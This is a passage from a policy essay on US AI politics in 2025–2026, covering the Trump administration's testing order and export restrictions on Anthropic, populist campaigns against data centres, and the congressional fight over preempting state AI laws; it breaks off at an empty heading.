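Trump answered Amodei within two days. During a trip to Ireland he told reporters that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. On 14 September he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax." Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes posts in which he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

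JD Vance was calmer. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*, he acknowledged that AI brought risks and said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly". But he found it suspicious that so many frontier companies were begging for regulation, and he compared their campaign to a Trojan horse.

Trump's and Vance's criticisms of the companies conflict. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", while Vance suspected them of seeking an advantage. Seeking an advantage would explain why the companies called for regulation, but if Trump is right that the rules could ruin them, their support is a reason to think they are sincere.

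Trump also departed from the usual accelerationist view of government, the libertarian one that officials should have less discretion, and boasted of how much he had. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and had stopped them, Anthropic in particular, from doing bad things.

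### A voluntary framework and an export ban

Trump began his second term with policies that accelerationists liked. He repealed Joe Biden's order on AI safety, and in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz became the first outside organisation senior White House officials called about AI policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

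In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House then prepared an executive order on AI testing. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that for several days Sacks and Musk seemed to have blocked the order. Trump signed it on 2 June after shortening the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

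According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse for companies to share information about software vulnerabilities and gave officials until 1 August to design tests for identifying "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The tests are classified, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, which, as Just Security observed, Trump could not lawfully have imposed without authority from Congress.

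Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a different power when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which can impose export controls on one company without a public rule. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June, and Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way past its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The letter therefore barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models.

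Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The company said other available models could do the same things, which cyber defenders did routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

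Access returned on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other companies could not tell what they would have to do to avoid a similar letter.

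### Licensing in practice

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said officials had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the company may release it to the public, though no single measure gave it that control. OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" request, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, so its agreement does not show that it felt free to refuse. In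 *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) adds that the public did not know which models the framework covered or who could see its rules.

One forced withdrawal and one delayed launch are little evidence from which to infer a system, but people with different politics inferred one before Conner did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, described an involuntary approval system on the day of OpenAI's restricted launch. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) followed three days later.

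A formal licensing system would give companies published criteria and a way to appeal. Without them, Conner warns, an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the process "almost vibes-based" and blamed officials who dismissed the risks and so never hired the necessary experts.

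These events support the accelerationists' fear that officials will use power over AI badly. They also undermine the idea that opposing new laws keeps the government out of AI. The administration blocked Anthropic's models without relying on any of the bills that accelerationists oppose, and the FRONTIER Act would have given the company a hearing. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the scramble over Fable is a reason to legislate quickly, even if the decision itself was right.

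Developers of open models may be hurt next. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that officials accepted Fable's return because Anthropic showed them classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove such safeguards, so a government that required them would most hurt the developers that Andreessen Horowitz and Dorsey want to protect.

### The Super Intelligence Force

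In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". He then invited technology executives to the White House to sign an accord. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump praised them for "tremendous self-policing".

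In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI and the government's dealings with companies, consumers and religious groups. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

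Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the force, at its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Michael to set up a way to report incidents. The safeguards coalition's bills cover similar subjects. Within a month of calling the danger a hoax, Trump had obtained promises of outside audits and put officials to work on loss of control. But the promises are voluntary, and Trump or a successor can disband the force at any time.

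### Why the tech right attacks safety advocates

Sacks and his allies criticise safety advocates more often than they criticise people who dislike AI altogether. This is odd, because most safety advocates are enthusiastic about technology and many work in Silicon Valley.

In an essay written before the 2026 midterms, Leicht attributes the tech right's attacks on AI safety advocates to Republican Party politics. The tech right gives Trump expertise, business connections and money, but few voters. It therefore does best on issues that most voters ignore, and must avoid fights with Republican factions that have large followings. If Sacks dismissed fears about jobs or children's mental health as scornfully as he dismisses fears of extinction, he would offend powerful Republicans, who might question his place in the president's circle. Safety advocates were a safer target because, in Leicht's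 words, there were "no AI safety senators".

Leicht accepts that old disputes within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes also contribute. Another, simpler explanation is that safety advocates propose detailed rules for developing models, so they threaten the tech right's main interest more directly than people who merely dislike chatbots do.

Later events fit Leicht's theory fairly well. In *AI #189*, Zvi describes attacks on effective altruism, the charitable movement many safety advocates come from, as the main tactic against the safety camp in October 2026. By then some Republicans in Congress had taken up frontier safety, which made the issue riskier to attack. Leading the Future, the accelerationists' super PAC, even spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

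## The populist case, on the left and on the right

Suppose an AI system learns to do a bookkeeper's job. A populist asks who will keep the money that used to be the bookkeeper's salary, and why nobody consulted the bookkeeper first. An accelerationist focuses instead on cheaper bookkeeping, and a safety researcher on what else the system can do.

Populists care less about what AI may do than about who controls it and who pays for it. Shaunna Thomas runs Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats that calls itself "not anti-technology". Before the 2026 midterms, the PAC held focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa. In *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, Thomas told Holzman that participants were generally open to using AI but saw it as a way for a few to gain more wealth and power. The PAC was looking for campaign messages, so it was likely to notice answers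 it could use.

Populists' worry about who owns AI would remain even if safety research succeeded. An AI that reliably obeys its owner could help the owner replace workers, monitor those who remain and influence elections, and testing whether the AI can help make biological weapons would not detect any of these uses. But if nobody can control the system, it hardly matters who owns it. Sanders addresses both possibilities by calling for a public stake in AI companies and a ban on superintelligence.

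### The left: power before money

In September 2026 Sanders told AI chief executives that if they truly cared about humanity's future, they should stop funding super PACs against candidates who want serious rules, according to Common Dreams' "F*ck the Consultants". He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also introduced a bill to pause large new AI data centres until there are federal rules on AI, according to electionodds.live's "AI index".

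Greg Casar, author of the token tax, says Americans are right to fear that AI will enrich a few billionaires while millions lose their jobs (Axios' *AI+ Government*). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that days before the election, House progressives proposed a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses.

Left populists want to share AI's profits, but Thomas says voters want limits on the companies' power first. When Trump suggested cash payments to communities that accept data centres, people in her focus groups saw the money as a short-term incentive to accept a technology they didn't trust. People could be just as suspicious of the funds that OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed, since a cheque from an AI company gives them no say in what the company does next.

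Guardrails Alliance started in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026). Its ally Tomorrow Together supports candidates who want rules for AI and data centres. Its leaders, according to Gage, are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

An industry super PAC gains influence when politicians fear its attack ads more than they value a new law. Both groups want to counter that influence by getting voters to punish candidates who accept the AI industry's help. Guardrails Alliance therefore opposed candidates of both parties whom Leading the Future had backed, including Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. Every candidate the two groups targeted in the general election lost, though most were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats.

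Better evidence for the strategy is that Greg Brockman reportedly withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

In October 2026, Thomas's advocacy group Guardrails Action and other progressive organisations sent candidates a letter demanding that they commit to safety regulation and warning that those who refused should expect "active, mobilized opposition", according to Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. Guardrails Action had also polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio on economic policies. About three-quarters supported guaranteed jobs for people laid off because of AI and guaranteed healthcare for people who lose their jobs, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More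 Politically Toxic* (2026).

Two days after the election, more than 50 groups sent the Democratic leaders in Congress a list of conditions for anyone who wants to chair a committee that deals with AI. According to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, a chair must support binding rules instead of voluntary pledges, oppose any federal law that overrides stronger state laws, and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, two members of the safeguards coalition, helped lead the effort.

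### The right: work, children and faith

Right populists also distrust billionaires but put more weight on the family, the church and the nation. At a conservative conference in September 2025, Josh Hawley attacked Silicon Valley's "transhumanist" ambitions, meaning the wish to remake or surpass human beings. He argued that only humans should drive cars and trucks or advise patients on critical treatments.

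Hawley has turned these views into bills, usually with a Democrat. One would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) for children. Another would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. A third, from early 2026, would make large new data centres supply their own electricity instead of drawing on the public grid. He also co-sponsored a bill to require government testing of frontier models, which puts him closer to the safeguards coalition on catastrophic risk than many Democrats.

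Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Two prominent evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, took a milder position in a May 2025 letter to Trump. They supported AI that cures diseases but warned him against autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, has campaigned to keep state AI laws, partly because states have used them to protect children.

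Republicans who agree with Bannon must contradict a president of their own party, whom Democrats who agree with Sanders are free to attack. Leicht argues that voters rarely believe a party that campaigns against something happening under its own government. Trump's administration has publicly tied itself to technology executives, and Trump has said that communities which reject data centres will become "backwards and poor" (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

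Populists on the left and right agree on who is to blame and on some immediate rules, such as keeping state laws and protecting children from chatbots. They disagree more about what a good society would do with AI. Sanders wants the public to own half of the biggest AI companies. Many conservatives would see that as handing the technology to another unaccountable elite, this one in Washington, and would rather give parents, local governments and juries the power to say no.

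Bannon and Sanders disagree less about immigration than one might expect. Both have attacked H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, for replacing Americans with cheaper workers. But Bannon wants deep cuts to immigration in general, and Sanders opposes mass deportations. Both would tell a laid-off programmer that his employer had betrayed him, but Bannon would add that foreigners were part of the problem.

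The right is divided over unions. Hawley has sponsored a bill to make employers reach first contracts with new unions faster, which puts him at odds with most of his party. Left populists treat unions as the main way for workers to control AI in their workplaces.

A left populist may dislike an AI companion because a company profits from lonely people and collects their secrets. A conservative Christian may also object on religious grounds, believing that the machine imitates a relationship that belongs to beings made in God's image. That objection would remain even if the companion were free, private and publicly owned.

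### From a zoning meeting to the ballot

The two movements cooperate best on data centres, because people can oppose the same building for different reasons. Lawfare describes rural conservatives worried about land allying with progressive climate and consumer groups. The campaign also has roots in the fight against pollution in Black neighbourhoods. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of it to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility.

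Most data centre disputes begin with one site. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, annexed 827 acres of farmland and held secret talks with a technology company about a data centre. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when residents found out, hundreds came to meetings and some formed the Protect Sand Springs Alliance. The secrecy gave people who disagreed about farmland or water a common grievance against the officials who had negotiated without them.

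The dispute extends beyond a data centre's neighbours because households too far away to hear the cooling fans may still face higher electricity bills. Suppose a utility with 100,000 households spends $60 million a year on lines and power stations for a data centre, and the data centre pays $36 million of that. The households have to cover the other $24 million, or $20 a month each.

In many places, residents can then collect signatures and force a vote. Citizens started more than half of November's measures, according to Capital B. These differed a lot in severity:

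- The most common approach was to cap a facility's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).
- Twelve Ohio cities voted on charter amendments to prohibit very large data centres. In Urbana and Hubbard, which voted on outright bans, about three-quarters of voters were in favour, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported.
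- The Ohio village of Perry chose conditions instead. Developers there must meet financial obligations tied to the jobs and tax revenue they promise, as WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) explains.
- A Kansas measure banned data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026).

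A cap of 25 megawatts rules out the data centers where companies train frontier models. If each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 25 megawatts can run about 12,500 chips. Musk's Memphis site had around 200,000 in 2025.

Voters limited data-centre development in 46 of the 47 measures they decided in 2026 up to 13 November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Clarksville, Arkansas, approved the financing of a data centre in two further votes on 1 December, so voters have now limited development in 46 of 49 measures. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December and a community in North Dakota on 15 December.

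Totals for election day alone range from 41 to 47 measures because trackers used different lists and some published while towns were still counting votes. The National Law Review counts industry defeats on 40 of 41 measures. The one exception on every list is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) finds that 77% of about 266,000 votes on local restrictions were in favour. Most of these votes were held where people were already angry enough to organise, so the result is weak evidence of how large the majority is elsewhere.

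A company can still win local support, as the developer Serverfarm did in Clarksville, Arkansas. It gave $150,000 to the local schools and opened an office in the town, and construction had begun before many residents knew about the project. About 65% of some 1,000 voters approved the financing, although it came with a 65% property tax cut for 30 years, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). A local Republican legislator promised more than 200 permanent jobs from the $6.6 billion project, or roughly one job per $33 million. These voters seem to have liked the offer, though Thomas may be right that voters dislike being bribed in principle.

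### Moratorium bills

Candidates discover local anger about data centres while campaigning and carry it to state capitals and Congress. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reported that William Lawrence, a Democrat in Michigan, did not plan to run against data centres, but voters kept raising them. He won a Republican seat. According to Rosado's *How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections* (2026), the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio all promised moratoriums. New York already has a one-year pause on new data centres above 50 megawatts.

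In Congress, the two parties' populists want different laws. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would pause data centre construction nationwide, even in counties that want it. The Community Control of Data Centers Act, which Tennessee Republican Tim Burchett introduced after the election, would only deny federal money to data centres that lack approval under state and local law.

Democrats themselves disagree. Climate Power, a group that wants the party to use the backlash against data centers, left open in a memo whether to seek "real, enforced guardrails" or a moratorium, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). Democrats also split over the Ratepayer Protection Act. House Democrats overwhelmingly supported the bill, but the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, called it a "fraud" and rallied Democrats to kill it. Rosado, a conservative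 columnist, says the act would make utilities collect money from developers before construction, while Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion article from the campaign for a national pause, calls its provisions nonbinding suggestions.

### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

Thomas says the public sees slowing down data centres as a way to slow down AI. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so the idea is reasonable. Heatmap finds that most cancelled data centres were cancelled because they could not get a local or state permit, so towns can stop projects.

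The Center for AI Safety wants to reduce catastrophic risk but doubts that blocking data centers will do so. Its *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* argues that a company refused in one state will build in another, and that under a national ban it would build abroad. The industry makes a similar argument. After the Ohio votes, a lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition hoped that the state would not go so far as to drive developers elsewhere.

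The centre's other argument, that training keeps getting more efficient, would hold even if no company could move. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, then in two years a data centre with no new chips can train a model that would need nine times as many chips today.

Computing power still matters. Suppose companies triple their chips every year while better methods triple what each chip achieves, for a ninefold gain each year. With the number of chips frozen, the same gain would take two years, or longer if researchers also need new chips to discover better methods. A worldwide freeze could therefore gain valuable time. A national freeze would gain less, and scattered local bans would gain very little.

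Timing also weakens the case for a moratorium. Many approved projects have legal protection from new local rules, so much of the construction already under way would continue even if a moratorium passed tomorrow. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI could become catastrophically dangerous before a shortage of data centres holds it back.

Local bans may also help some of the companies that populists dislike. The National Law Review's lawyers expect existing data centres to face less competition and perhaps to charge higher rents. Companies that already have their chips running would benefit, and newcomers would pay more. Accelerationists usually make this warning about safety laws, but the effect seems more likely with local bans.

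The better argument for a moratorium is that it gives companies a reason to accept other rules. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, the pause ends when federal AI rules exist, so companies that want to build would have a reason to stop blocking those rules. The Kansas ban gives them no such reason, because it lasts ten years whatever Congress does about dangerous models. Conditions like Perry's may have no effect on safety, because a company that pays for its own power and keeps its promises on jobs can still train whatever it likes.

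The campaign may have an indirect effect by electing people who support stronger measures. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race after speaking out about data centres, is among the newly elected progressives who favour steps such as a pause in AI development. But people who voted for him to keep electricity cheap were not necessarily voting for such steps.

### Should safety advocates join the populists?

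Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that a March 2026 protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Protests against data centres draw crowds that size in small towns. Some members of the safeguards coalition, and many halt advocates, conclude that they should talk about jobs, children and electricity bills.

Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will write AI laws for whichever organised groups turn up. Researchers will never have as much money as the industry, so they need allies with votes. McCoy thinks people can worry about their jobs first and still believe that AI might escape control. McCoy traces both the immediate harms and the risk of losing control to the same cause, a few investors and executives with no restraints on them.

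John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but is willing to take "side roads" to the subject. A parent who comes to a meeting about chatbots might stay to hear about superintelligence. The Israeli news site ynet credits this approach with much of the safety camp's success in November. Its *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) says campaigners translated an abstract fear of extinction into concern about lost jobs and children's safety, and opposition to local data centres.

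Leicht, who had warned against building a mass movement at all, thinks concern about extinction would get lost once it was turned into popular demands. The demands that draw crowds, such as data-centre moratoriums and child-safety laws, don't necessarily make good policy on catastrophic risk. Technical measures such as licensed evaluators or a better computing threshold don't mobilise the public. He believes the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could ruin both.

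In Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, Shakeel Hashim argued that politicians could win votes by blaming AI for rising prices, but he called a moratorium proposed by the Democratic congressman Frank Pallone "crude and likely to backfire".

Angry language has other dangers. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a young man who had written about extinction from AI. Transformer's article argues that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence. That is plausible, but the suspect had already found a campaign group's online forum.

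Leicht's fear that populists will forget extinction looks less justified than it did in 2025. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Casar took up the issue after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence. Guardrails Action's poll included a question on whether AI could eventually threaten human survival, and around three in five voters in each state agreed that it could. The November letter to Democratic leaders mentioned risks from advanced AI as well as harm to workers, consumers and children. The best test of that fear will come when legislators have to trade one demand for another, for instance by giving up outside evaluation of models to get a law on electricity bills.

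The coalition's pro-technology allies are a greater concern. In the same poll, about three-quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate with money from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. Leading the Future is one such super PAC, but so are those that Anthropic helps fund to support safety rules. In a Common Dreams opinion article, the Guardrails team makes little distinction between the companies and points out that Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026.

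Some populists make exceptions. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, one of the groups behind the November letter, would prefer that no AI super PACs existed, but he told The New Republic, in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, that he was glad some of the money supported regulation. A candidate attacked for taking Anthropic's money would struggle to explain that distinction in a 30-second advertisement.

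The two sides also disagree about how long they can wait. The letter's signatories oppose any federal law that would override stronger state rules, and they expect more from a Democratic Congress. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, Leicht favoured accepting limits on state laws in exchange for federal oversight of frontier models. He thought there was little time to wait for a better bill.

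## The fight over state AI laws and the proposed federal bargain

Leicht and the groups that wrote to Democratic leaders in November 2026 disagree about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption is based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that Congress can preempt state laws explicitly, by forbidding states to enforce certain laws. A court can also find that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one.

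Every camp had to take a side because most of America's binding AI rules are state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. They covered subjects as different as children's chatbots, cloned voices and hiring software, so one sentence in a federal bill could override laws that unconnected groups had worked for.

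The industry complains that a company selling the same product in every state may have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thinks small businesses suffer most. The complaint is weaker for frontier models, because New York amended its law to resemble California's.

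### A ban, a ceiling or a floor

Suppose one state requires AI companies to report serious incidents within 24 hours and its neighbour has no such law. Congress could override state laws in three ways, with very different results.

| What Congress passes | Deadline in the strict state | Deadline in the neighbour | Proposal of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on state laws, with no federal rule | None | None | 2025 state-law moratorium |
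| A 72-hour federal standard that replaces state laws (a ceiling) | 72 hours | 72 hours | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| A 72-hour federal minimum that states may exceed (a floor) | 24 hours | 72 hours | Trahan's revision of November 2026 |

When Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that the Supreme Court does not let Congress forbid states to legislate in a field unless Congress also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Banning state AI laws without such a scheme was therefore legally risky as well as unpopular.

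A floor raises a different problem because somebody must decide which law is stricter. California's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours when lives are in immediate danger, and longer otherwise. If a court compared the two laws clause by clause, companies would have to obey the stricter clauses of each, which is close to the patchwork they complain about.

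### How the moratorium failed

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI. Republicans put the moratorium in the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules allow such bills to contain only provisions that affect the budget, so senators changed the moratorium so that states that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

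Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz also supported it. They argued that the patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in the race with China.

Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Demand Progress organised more than 140 civil society groups. On Steve Bannon's show, the conservative activist Mike Davis told viewers to call their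 senators about an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had signed a letter asking the Republican leader to drop it. Two other Republicans had doubts.

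Cruz therefore concentrated on Blackburn. On the last weekend of June they agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. But a law would have lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Almost any rule burdens somebody, so companies could have challenged the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

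She abandoned the deal on Monday night and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. Until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, she said, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*). The Senate voted after four in the morning on 1 July 2025. Cruz voted to delete his own proposal, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

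The 99–1 vote exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Cruz as saying that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. An opponent, Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media, also thought it might have survived hours before the vote. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, senators who wanted the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting for it. The vote is much better evidence that a ban on state laws without federal rules had few defenders than that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

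### Why such different groups could work together

The opponents had different concerns and needed to agree only that Congress should not take power from the states. Governors wanted to keep their authority. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, feared that AI companies would be free to sell dangerous products to children. Safety advocates wanted California and New York to pass laws on frontier models, and populists on the left and right saw preemption as a gift to a wealthy elite.

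One safety advocate wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Blackburn was worried about the wrong dangers but understood the logic of the moratorium perfectly. An alliance of this kind is good at stopping bills but finds it much harder to write one, because its members must choose which laws to keep and what to offer in return for the others.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's later proposal shows how quickly the alliance could split. It would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk, publish reports and answer to the Department of Homeland Security, but it would also override state laws on the same subject, according to a summary from her office. Blackburn had earlier defeated preemption, but she was willing to use it once Congress had federal rules to replace the state laws.

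### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump and House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Leaders considered adding rules to protect children online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). Those rules might have separated child-safety groups from the other opponents. But Bullock (2025) noted that four days after the attempt began, nobody had published the text, so people who distrusted the industry had to guess which state laws would survive. Negotiators left preemption out of the bill.

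Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. He told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can’t block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

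DeSantis was right, since a president can sue a state or try to withhold federal money from it, but only Congress or a court can override its law. The administration also wanted legislation, and Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) reports that the order asked for a proposal that would spare state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and governments' own use of AI. These exemptions covered much of what had brought Republicans into the earlier alliance. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, summed up the main objection to the moratorium as "you can’t preempt something with nothing".

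The framework the White House published in March 2026 offered little to people worried about catastrophe. It would have overridden state laws on developers' liability and created no new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). House Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a package of child-safety bills. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* called this a third attempt.

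Officials had more success with direct pressure. In February the White House told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. One primary cannot show that voters cared about AI, but he won it despite defying the White House.

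The administration has two main arguments in court. The first is that a state law interferes with trade between states, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. That became harder to argue in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California keep a pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states. The second is that a federal regulatory scheme overrides state laws that conflict with it. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement applying this argument to laws like Colorado's AI Act, but the argument is weak while Congress has passed no general AI law that Colorado's could conflict with.

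The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the Colorado law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI. Colorado replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court ruled. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to change it, but the state had already postponed the law in 2025. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still left open whether the task force or the commission would get a ruling before Congress acted.

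### The grand bargain

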